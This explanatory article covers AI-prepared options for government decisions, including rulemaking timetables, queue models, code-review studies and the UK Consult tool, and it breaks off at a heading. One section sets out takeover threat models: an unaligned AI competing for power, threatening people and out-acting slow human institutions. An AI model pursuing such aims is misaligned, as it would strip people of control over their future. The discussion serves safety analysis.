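# AI-drafted options and decision support as a way to speed up human institutions

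## What does it mean for AI to prepare a decision that people then make?

AI decision support means using AI to do the work that comes before a decision, while people keep the power to make it. A ministry might ask a language model (software that reads and writes text) to summarize ten thousand replies to a public consultation or to draft a regulation. A military staff might have it sketch plans, known as courses of action, for a commander. The attraction is mostly speed. Institutions can take months or years to respond to a problem, and some of that time goes into reading, analysis and writing. The worry is that people who are given ready-made options may approve them without really choosing.

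### From a problem to a response

Organisations seldom decide anything in a single moment. In *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976) examined 25 decision processes for which organisations had no ready procedure. They defined a decision as a "specific commitment to action", usually a commitment of resources, and the process as everything from the first stimulus to that commitment. They found three broad phases (identification, development and selection), but organisations did not always move straight through them. An interruption could send people back to an earlier point, and the eventual solution could look very different from what anyone had expected.

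A decision cycle runs a little further than the decision itself, from noticing a problem to carrying out the chosen response. For example, if an imaginary consumer safety ministry decides to recall an electric heater whose plug overheats, the decision alone doesn't remove any heaters from people's homes.

| Stage | In the heater case | Preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hospitals report burns, and someone connects the reports | No |
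| Framing | Officials settle whether the problem is one factory's plugs or the safety standard for all plugs | No |
| Evidence | Staff collect incident reports, sales figures and laboratory tests | Yes |
| Options | Staff list possible responses: a warning, a recall, a sales ban, a new standard | Yes |
| Assessment | Analysts estimate costs, legal risks and injuries avoided | Yes |
| Drafting | Lawyers write the order and the reasons for it | Yes |
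| Consultation and negotiation | Manufacturers, retailers and other ministries comment and bargain | No |
| Authorisation | The minister adopts, amends or rejects the proposal | No |
| Implementation | Shops clear their shelves and owners send heaters back | No |

Preparation means the four stages from evidence to drafting. Software can also help at other stages, and might detect a cluster of burns before any hospital does. But framing the problem requires a judgement, because if officials treat the heater as one factory's mistake, nobody will draft a new standard for plugs. Consultation depends on people outside the ministry giving their time. In authorisation, people with the power to decide adopt, amend or reject a proposal, and the ministry cannot hand this stage to software without changing who decides.

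What comes out of preparation is usually an option set: the list of choices that reaches the people who decide, often with an assessment of each. Whoever compiles the list holds agenda power, which is influence over an outcome that comes from deciding which options anyone considers. Civil servants held it long before there were language models. A minister who sees only "recall" and "warning" will not choose to subsidise safer plugs. Wording matters as well. A framing effect is a change in people's choice that comes from how someone describes equivalent options, such as a recall that "reaches 70 per cent of owners" and one that "misses 30 per cent". (This has little to do with the framing stage, which fixes the question that officials work on.)

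### The ladder of help

The usual way to describe how much a machine does is a ladder, and the best-known one came out of work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface steer vehicles and mechanical arms far below. The water is murky and the signal may lag, so it makes sense to hand the computer short stretches of work, such as taking a nut off a bolt. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels for how much to hand over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave them in roughly this form:

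1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
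10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Suppose the ministry at first uses software only to condense four thousand incident reports into two pages. The ladder doesn't cover this kind of help, because a summary offers no options. Parasuraman and colleagues cover it by splitting automation into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The ministry's software would rank high on the first two scales but at level 1, fully manual, on the third. A minister could then truthfully say that people make every decision, even though software selects nearly everything they read.

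Next the ministry asks for options. Level 2 calls for a complete set, which makes sense for a mechanical arm with a handful of movements but little sense for a heater, where the possible responses are open-ended. Any list a model writes is already a selection, so in policy work level 2 becomes level 3 from the start. If the software also ranks the options, it needs weights, such as how much cost to retailers is worth accepting to avoid one burn. Unless someone in the ministry supplies them, the ranking will contain weights that nobody there chose.

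At level 4 the minister gets one recommendation, a recall, with the order already drafted. At level 5 her approval also starts the recall, and notices go out to shops as she signs. At level 6 the recall starts in 48 hours unless she objects. If she is busy and does nothing, the heater therefore stays on sale at levels up to 5 but is withdrawn at level 6, which may well be an improvement when the heater burns people. From level 7 upwards she learns of the recall afterwards, if at all, so she is the decision-maker in name only.

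Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Critics complain that a single scale from manual to automatic implies that more help from a machine always means less human control, which need not be true. A minister who asks the software for the strongest argument against each option gets more help and probably more control. Both schemes also describe an operator and a machine, so they leave out the consultation and negotiation among the many people in a ministry.

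Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep the ladder but define its five rungs by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An AI agent here is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They treat the choice of rung as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting in-house agents by risk, adopts the same roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly, whereas a consultant may only be able to send comments, after which the agent rewrites the plan. This difference matters to a minister because authorising a decision includes the power to amend it, and a consultant has lost some of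 that power despite seeing every draft.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 software developers, found that most would accept work that AI had produced but would not give up the decision. For design and for work with other people, they typically wanted only suggestions from AI, and wanted to do the work themselves as well as make the decisions. This is weak evidence about ministers, because the developers were describing their own tasks, and people may not keep to their stated limits when they face a deadline.

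### Deciding, ratifying and rubber-stamping

Suppose the software misreads a serial number. Last year's heater caused the burns, but the draft order recalls the model from the year before.

Suppose an AI drafts a recall recommendation that names the wrong heater. A minister decides when she weighs the options herself and could have settled on another. She would probably ask which heaters burned whom, and find the mistake that way. She ratifies when she accepts a choice that others have worked out, after examining it closely enough that she would have rejected a bad one. She might have someone check the serial numbers against the hospital reports without reconsidering whether a recall is needed. She rubber-stamps when she approves the proposal without that scrutiny, so she recalls the wrong heater.

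A minister's signature looks the same whether she is ratifying a proposal or rubber-stamping it. Her approval rate does not help much either, since a minister who approves every proposal may be careless or may have excellent staff. The difference is what she would have done with a bad proposal, and the only direct way to learn that is to watch what happens when she gets one.

Rubber-stamping often goes together with automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it, but either can occur without the other. A tired minister can approve a human colleague's draft without examining it, and a diligent one can study a machine's draft for an hour and then explain away a hospital report that contradicts it. The working conditions that encourage both are not new. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how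 automation was creating jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Experiments can measure how often people in such jobs catch a machine's errors.

Deliberation can also be lost, even when a minister ratifies with care. Deliberation means weighing reasons, usually with others, in a way that can change what people want or choose. Officials who argue about the heater for a month may end up caring about plug standards, which none of them did at the start. Checking a finished proposal for mistakes seldom changes what people care about.

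### Aligned does not mean correct

Some of these worries would shrink if the ministry could be sure that its AI was trying to do what the ministry wanted. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls such an AI aligned with its operator, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he used the more specific name "intent alignment". An AI aligned in this sense would not slant a set of options towards some purpose of its own.

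An aligned system could still be wrong. Christiano compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible but may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realise that the operator would mind one. In his example, an AI goes to the shop for apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to get the operator what they wanted. He defines alignment by motives, so more knowledge makes an assistant better but not more aligned. A fully aligned system could therefore produce the order for the wrong heater, and trusting its intentions gives the minister no reason to skip checking the serial numbers.

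The definition gets harder to apply when the operator is an institution. Christiano concedes that "what the operator wants" is an even more troublesome idea than "trying", and his examples involve one person. A ministry's wishes might be those of the minister or those of the parliament that wrote the law, which may differ. He adds that an aligned AI should judge when to ask, weighing the question's importance against the annoyance of the interruption, and that it may judge badly. Software that serves a ministry in a hurry will settle many questions by guessing, including some that the minister would have wanted to be asked.

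### Why AI safety writers care

Many AI safety researchers worry about AI that is not aligned with people and competes with them for resources and power, which gives these researchers a further reason to ask how fast human institutions can decide. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent, and asks whether humans could then expect about 99 per cent of the long-run future to go the way they like.

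The case for yes uses a symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, there are 100 equal players. If every human group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, no player has an edge, so each expects 1% of the total and the human groups together expect 99%.

The argument depends mostly on that "if", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence, and "stealing" only means copying. Christiano offers the assumption as a premise for other arguments and lists some ten ways it could fail even if people solve alignment. For instance,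 an AI might threaten to kill people, who might have no comparable threat to make. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, suggested in the comments that the assumption works better as a goal that people should try to make true.

AI decision support seems to be a large part of any attempt to ensure that people make the decisions, because unaided humans could hardly match the planning of an advanced AI. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes AI systems that think very quickly, exist in great numbers and have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, so that the world becomes hard for people to understand. Aligned AI would give humans planners of the same quality.

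When an AI prepares a plan for people, they still have to adopt it. A unified AI actor is an AI system, or many copies acting together, that pursues one aim without negotiating among separate owners. It can go from plan to action without authorisation. Suppose it works out on a Monday that whoever buys a certain group of chip factories will gain a great deal, and the humans' AI works this out the same day. The humans now have a matching strategy, but the proposal must go to a finance ministry, a cabinet and perhaps several allied governments that distrust one another. By the time they agree, someone else owns the factories. The symmetry argument treats each group of humans as one player that picks a move and makes it, but most human groups large enough to matter don't work that way.

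Wei Dai raised a related objection, that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would not, such as failing to understand a subtle plan, so an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that does not, especially when unaligned AIs are around to exploit them. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than an instruction to start a car company.

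That would remove most of the delay, since nobody would have to approve the factory purchase. It would also put the person at about level 7 on the undersea ladder, where they hear about the AI's moves after it has made them. One person with one trustworthy AI might accept that, but it is more to ask of a parliament. Its members could argue later about what the influence is for, but they would have to settle at the start who holds it.

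## How much of the delay can faster preparation remove?

Faster preparation can save at most the time that preparation used to take. People who promise large savings often forget this limit.

Call the length of a decision cycle T, and let p be the share of it that goes on preparation. If AI makes preparation s times faster, preparation shrinks from pT to pT/s, while the other stages still take (1−p)T. Dividing the old length by the new one gives

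speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors don't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1−p).

Suppose the ministry with the overheating heaters decides to write a new safety standard for plugs. The process takes 36 months, and preparation accounts for 12 of them, so p is one third. If AI makes preparation ten times faster, those 12 months become 1.2 and the standard arrives after 25.2 months. If preparation takes no time, the standard arrives after 24 months, about five weeks sooner.

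The answer changes a great deal with p. For the same 36-month cycle:

| Share of time spent on preparation | Preparation 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 30 months | 25.2 months | 24 months |
| One half | 27 months | 19.8 months | 18 months |
| Three quarters | 22.5 months | 11.7 months | 9 months |
| Nine tenths | 19.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.6 months |

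The value of p has to be a share of elapsed time, but people tend to think of their work in hours, so it is easy to get wrong. A lawyer may spend 40 hours on a draft that takes three months to finish because it keeps sitting in other people's inboxes. A tool that saves her 30 of those hours helps her, but it brings the standard forward by at most four working days. Overlapping tasks cause a similar error. If economists estimate the costs while she drafts and finish after she does, faster drafting saves no elapsed time.

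The formula also holds the other 24 months fixed, but that time could grow if quick drafting sends reviewers more than they can read, or shrink if better options help people decide.

### The timetable of a federal rule

Federal rulemaking in the United States is a good test because much of its timetable is public. An agency that wants a new regulation must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them, and publish a final rule with its reasons. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, also reviews "significant" rules, roughly those with large economic effects or new legal or policy questions. A 1993 executive order gives it up to 90 days for each review, and it can get extensions.

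The internal steps for transport rules appear in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which took effect in May. For a significant rule, the sequence looks like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Two committees approve the start | Each meets about once a month; a senior official can waive this |
| Other offices in the department review the draft | 7 days to comment, then 14 to revise |
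| The White House reviews the proposal | Up to 90 days, plus any extension |
| The public comments | Typically 60 days |
| Staff consider the comments and write the final rule | No set period |
| The department and the White House review the final rule | As for the proposal |
| The rule waits before taking effect | 60 days for a major rule, unless there is good cause |

For a major rule, a legal category that mostly covers rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more, the comment period and the final wait come to 120 days, and drafting tools cannot shorten either. If the White House uses its full 90 days and the department's offices use their 21 days both times, the total reaches 342 days. A significant rule must also normally spend six months on a published list of planned regulations before the department issues it, although that wait can overlap with the other steps. Rules that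 would cost the economy $100 million a year need an extra round of public comment.

Actual rules take far longer than that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Its 2012 report on the workplace safety regulator, *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting*, found that 58 standards took more than seven years on average.

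So the formal periods explain about one year of a typical four, leaving three years that the law doesn't set. If those three years were all preparation, doing it ten times faster would cut the total to under sixteen months. But the auditors attributed the delays in workplace standards to a growing number of procedural requirements, shifting priorities, and the demanding test that courts apply. Better tools might help staff satisfy a procedure or prepare for court, but they don't do much about a new administration that has lost interest in the rule.

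The Department of Transportation's own procedures are a small example of how hard it is to tell what caused a delay. The department proposed them on 16 May 2025 and closed the comment period a month later, having received 18 comments, most of them supportive. It published the final rule ten months after that, on 27 April 2026. The rule largely restored procedures the department had used before 2021 and changed little from the proposal. Reading the comments would not have taken ten months, and though legal analysis may have taken some of the time, the delay seems to have come much more from the document waiting its turn.

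### The 20-minute draft

In January 2026 the investigative news outlet ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the same department planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. According to meeting notes, the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought this was possible because it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini.

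The 30-day target covers the steps before the White House first sees the proposal. On the current timetable, the department's own review of a draft can take 21 of those days, which would leave nine for approval to start, evidence, cost estimates, the draft, the legal check and the Secretary's signature. Officials could meet the target by waiving steps. Even if they did, and also produced the final rule within 30 days of the comment period closing, the rule would still take about 360 days, including two full White House reviews, 60 days of comments and the 60 days before a major rule takes effect. That would be a large improvement on four years, but most of it would come from staff, lawyers and politicians no longer leaving the document untouched for months, and very little from the 20-minute draft.

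Drafting is also only one part of preparation. If writing takes three months of a 36-month cycle, removing 90 per cent of it shortens the cycle to 33.3 months. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. His sample document resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one attendee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

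A staff member remembered the presenter describing much of a rule's preamble, the explanation that accompanies the legal text, as "word salad". But under the department's procedures, the preamble to a final rule has to answer each significant issue that commenters raised and explain why the department thinks the rule is justified. If nobody has worked out the answers, a fluent preamble hides that. Under the same procedures, staff who lack the data for a cost estimate are supposed to commission a study, at least for discretionary rules that add burdens and aren't urgent. Drafting with Gemini doesn't shorten the study itself, such as one measuring how often brakes fail on wet rails.

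Public evidence since January falls short of the plan. ProPublica had reported, citing a staff member briefed on the matter, that the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule. In April, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) still described the Gemini project as reportedly planned, and noted that the Treasury had reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. By August, the Transportation Department's AI use plans included sorting public comments and detecting their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report. Those uses help staff read comments rather than draft rules. It is unclear whether any rule has gone from a Gemini draft to the Federal Register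 faster than it otherwise would have, so the 30-day target remains an ambition.

### Queues

Zerzan also told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, and that "we're flooding the zone". If the drafts do come in a flood, somebody still has to review them, and the simplest queue model gives an idea of what happens next.

Let λ be the number of drafts that arrive each month and μ the number that reviewers can handle. A new draft finds on average L others in the office, and each needs 1/μ of a month, as does the new one. Its total time in the office is therefore W = (L + 1)/μ. A standard result called Little's law says that the average number in a queue equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends there, so L = λW. Substituting this and solving for W gives

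W = 1/(μ−λ)

The model assumes that drafts arrive at random, review times vary a lot, and reviewers take drafts in order. W includes review time.

If reviewers can handle 10 drafts a month and 8 arrive, the average draft spends half a month with them. If 9.5 arrive, it spends two months, so increasing the number of drafts by less than a fifth quadruples the delay. This happens because reviewers with little slack rarely catch up after a busy week. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two drafts a month. After a year it holds about 24 drafts, and a new one waits well over two months before anyone opens it.

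Review takes longer with fewer reviewers, just as it does with more drafts, and an office that drafts more with a smaller staff faces both delays. ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. In the model, losing one tenth of review capacity doubles the average time per draft, from half a month to a month, when 8 drafts arrive each month.

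Real reviewers sometimes take drafts out of order, and they keep the queue from growing forever. They can put urgent drafts first or send bad ones straight back. They can also read less carefully or hand some of the reading to a machine, which keeps the queue short by changing what a review involves. Ministries rarely record which of these they choose. Software companies do so incidentally, because their tools log every change and approval.

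### Counting what gets through

At one such company, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they each got merged into the product within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

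The reviewers did not read twice as much. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have no comment, but it is hard to believe that the changes suddenly became so much better.

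Individual changes did not get through faster either. He and colleagues found that changes the company labelled as AI-authored took about 22 per cent longer from first commit to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The labelled changes may have been harder, so AI may not be the cause of the whole difference. A company can double its output while each item takes longer, and the time per item matters to an institution that wants to respond quickly to one emergency.

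Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-authored changes. The old reviews may have been more thorough than necessary. He and colleagues warn, however, that these measures miss faults that take a long time to surface. A regulator would have less room for error, because a software firm can reverse a bad change in an afternoon, whereas the Transportation Department normally reviews an existing rule every ten years.

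This was one company with unlimited AI tools and keen management, and developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Using their more cautious method, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.5 times at the actual level of AI use. They consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

A much larger data set shows the gains shrinking between writing code and releasing finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more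 releases (versions meant for users). Across four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production function in which AI output and human effort complement each other. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work. From one upwards, enough code can make up for any shortage of human work. They estimate 0.25, close to the useless end. To see what this means, give code X and human effort H equal weight and start both at 1. Output is then

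Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by 26 per cent. The equal weights used here are only for illustration. As with the plug standard, a stage that AI does not change limits the gain, but here it limits the amount of output rather than how soon it arrives.

The human stages are probably harder to shorten in a ministry than in software development, because a regulation needs the consent of people who may not want it, and software usually doesn't. On the other hand, Demirer and colleagues count releases, and an agency might not want more rules. If it uses AI to produce the same number of rules with less work, λ stays the same and the queue doesn't grow. The problem arises when managers order more drafts because they are easier to produce, and Zerzan's remarks suggest that at least one senior official would.

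*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of developers who answered a survey had used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and its interviews suggested that growing volume may be pushing them to do so. Depending on the use, between 13 and 23 per cent let AI comment without a person in the loop. This raises μ, but it also moves part of the authorisation into software, which the queue formula does not account for.

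### Everyone else can draft too

An institution can choose how many drafts its own staff produce, but it cannot control how much the public writes to it, and AI makes writing to the government easier too.

People can flood a consultation with fake comments without using AI. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Many repeated the same text, so they were fairly easy to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed that language models can make fake comments much harder to spot. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, he used a model that is now very outdated to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health coverage in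 Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did about as well as chance. He told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

The U.S. Department of Transportation must consider every comment that arrives on time and answer each significant issue. Ten thousand copies of one complaint raise only one issue, and software can group them. The department's sorting tool is meant for this, and Consult, a British government tool, does the same with replies to consultations. Different technical objections would be harder to handle. A trade association that used to pay lawyers for five good objections could have an AI write two hundred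 plausible ones, and staff would have to find out which were significant.

The "direct final rule", a quick route for uncontroversial changes such as updating a form, looks especially vulnerable to automated objections. The department publishes the rule, and it takes effect if nobody submits an adverse comment, which is one that the department judges to be critical of the rule or to suggest a material change. If someone does submit one, the department may have to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal. This worked well enough when objecting to a form took someone an afternoon, but it would work less well if a program could object to everything. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale yet, and the department could tighten its definition of an adverse comment, but institutions that gain speed from AI should expect to lose some of it to automated objections.

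### Better options might speed up the decision itself

So far the time for choosing has stayed fixed or grown, but good preparation arguably shortens it. Cutting the other 24 months of the plug standard by 5 per cent would save 1.2 months, as much as going from tenfold faster preparation to instant preparation. With tenfold faster preparation, cutting those 24 months by a quarter would shorten the whole cycle from 25.2 months to 19.2.

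The best-known evidence comes from Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), which compared how the top teams of eight microcomputer firms had made major decisions, relying mainly on interviews. She found that the fast teams used more information than the slow ones and weighed more alternatives, several at a time. The slow teams tended to look at one option until it failed and then search for another.

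Her explanation is plausible. People can see an option's weaknesses sooner when they compare it with another, and a team that already has a second choice can drop the first without starting over. People are also less likely to stake their reputations on one option when several are under consideration. AI could make this much easier, since a ministry that can work up only one standard today could work up four.

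The study covered only eight firms in one young industry and drew its findings from the cases themselves, so it proposed a theory more than it tested one. It also can't rule out that able executives were simply both quicker and better informed. Judge and Miller (1991) ran a test in 32 organisations from three industries and found that considering more alternatives at once was associated with faster decisions in all three. Faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, the fast-moving industry, which is a reason not to assume speed is valuable everywhere. Baum and Wally (2003) followed the firms of 318 chief executives over several years and found that quicker strategic decisions predicted later growth and profit. All of these findings are correlational, and none of the studies involved AI.

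The time saved also depends on where the options came from. The fast executives Eisenhardt studied kept up with current figures on their own operations and argued about the alternatives together, so they already knew the material by the time they chose. A minister who receives four polished standards on Monday morning has not had those arguments. She may need a week to understand the options as well as those executives did, and if she skips that week, she saves time but judges the options less well.

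The fast firms Eisenhardt studied also ended disagreements quickly. When a team could not reach consensus, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice. A Secretary of Transportation can settle an argument inside the department that way, but the proposal still goes out for 60 days of public comment, and she is supposed to read the comments before fully making up her mind.

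## What time savings have been measured so far?

The speed-up formula depends on how much faster AI makes preparation and what share of the whole cycle preparation takes up. Governments and armed forces have published many figures for the first, some of them very large, but they seldom publish preparation's share of the cycle. Most of their figures cover a single task, such as sorting letters from the public.

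### Fifty thousand replies in two hours

The best-documented case is Consult, which a unit inside the British government built to analyse replies to public consultations. The tool proposes themes for each question, which officials edit and approve. A language model then marks the themes that each reply mentions. Without the tool, officials or contractors read a sample of replies, agree on a list of themes and then go through all the replies themselves.

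The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed how England and Wales regulate their water companies, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence. The UK government reported in an October 2025 press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, that the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These figures appear to be measured, but the government didn't give a time for sorting the same responses by hand, so nobody can calculate how much time the tool saved. The experts can only have checked a sample, because 22 hours for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds per response.

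The responses were also less varied than their number suggests. About 48,300 came through four organised campaigns, one of which supplied 970 copies of a single template. Only 1,605 people and organisations used the commission's online form. Water companies, regulators and environmental groups often sent long documents instead, which policy experts read one by one. The 24 hours do not include that reading, although it probably covered much of the most technical evidence.

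The call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, and the commission published its summary of the responses on 21 July, 89 days later. Manual analysis can take months, so without Consult the commission might have struggled to read every response in that time, or it might have read only a sample and reported on the same day. If the reporting date was more or less fixed, faster sorting helped the commission take more responses into account but did not bring the decision forward. The government claimed that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but did not estimate by how much. After the commission reported, ministers still had to respond and consult on the proposals.

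### How good is the sorting?

A fast tool saves no time if officials have to redo its work, so accuracy belongs with the timings. The usual measure is the F1 score. Suppose a reply to the heater consultation mentions fire risk, cost and plug design, and the tool ticks only the first two. Count the themes that the tool and the reviewer both ticked (2), those that only the tool ticked (0) and those that only the reviewer ticked (1). Then

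F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + tool only + reviewer only) = 4/5 = 0.8

A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The evaluators average the score over all the replies.

On the water responses, Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 against one group of human experts and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. In the same press release, the government made the more striking comparison that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to match a group and each human group had one. If a third group of people agreed with each of the others 55 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 40 per cent of replies, the third group would match at least one of the others on 55 + 55 − 40 = 70 per cent of replies without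 being any better than they are. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that Consult is about as consistent with people as people are with one another.

The largest test used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers and left the themes Consult had assigned unchanged for 73 per cent of them. Consult's average F1 score was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two people who reviewed the same answers. The human figure came from the first phase of the evaluation and the Consult figure from the second. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases, so some of Consult's advantage may come from clearer themes.

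In the same evaluation, Consult also sorted answers from a campaign website. In the first phase, it scored only about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. The evaluators found this encouraging. But the score nearly doubled between phases, so it seems to depend at least as much on how the reviewers worked as on how well the tool did.

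Reviewers in these tests saw Consult's ticks before making their own choices, which probably affected the results a lot. Britain's Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that this tool scored 0.75 against analysts who had sorted the replies without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when officials started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different consultations, so the gap may have several causes, but it is consistent with people tending to leave the tool's answers unchanged.

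### The time that people still spend

Reviewers in the benefits consultation took a median of 19 seconds to check each answer, and longer answers took longer. At 19 seconds each, the 70,738 answers in the second phase would take about 370 hours to check. The true figure was probably higher, because a few slow answers pull the average above the median. The evaluators didn't time anyone doing the same job without the tool, so these figures don't show how much time it saved. If reviewers were quick partly because they accepted the ticks too readily, that would also help explain the high agreement.

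Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the tool's first live test, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked the themes the tool had ticked for each answer. They took a median of 23 seconds an answer and left 60 per cent of answers unchanged. Agreeing the list of themes was much harder. Several officials went through repeated rounds of merging, splitting and renaming themes, and the later rounds were no less tiring. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process was too labour-intensive to use again in that form, though they noted that drawing up a list by hand is also demanding.

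The officials' own changes to the list of themes seem to have caused some of the later work. While checking, they marked about 14 per cent of answers as raising something the list didn't cover. On review, they often found that Consult's original, longer list had covered the point, and they advised other departments to change fewer themes. But some of the changes were made for good reasons, such as splitting one theme about discrimination law into a separate theme for each group that the law protects. The officials had reason to want control over the list because they knew what they would have to decide.

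In the Scottish case, checking the AI's work would account for only a small part of the time between the consultation and the response. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, the consultation ran from 20 December 2024 to 14 February 2025 and drew 2,207 responses. Six questions needed this kind of analysis, so there were at most about 13,000 answers. At 23 seconds each, checking them would take 85 hours, or around two working days for each of the six reviewers, and somewhat longer with the slow answers. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, from May 2025, gave the end of June as the date for Scotland's response, four and a half months after the consultation closed. Officials spent some of that period on policy questions, and said they were grateful to have more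 time for them. Nobody has estimated how long the response would have taken without Consult.

The government's largest figure is a forecast that Consult will save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth £20 million. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives the same £20 million as its estimate of everything the government spends on analysing consultations. The forecast therefore appears to count all the manual work as saved, without subtracting the time spent agreeing themes or checking ticks. Officials hope that later users won't have to check every answer, which would bring the real saving closer to the forecast. As of September 2026, the unit was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, was not accepting new ones, and planned a wider release in 2027.

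### Compared with what?

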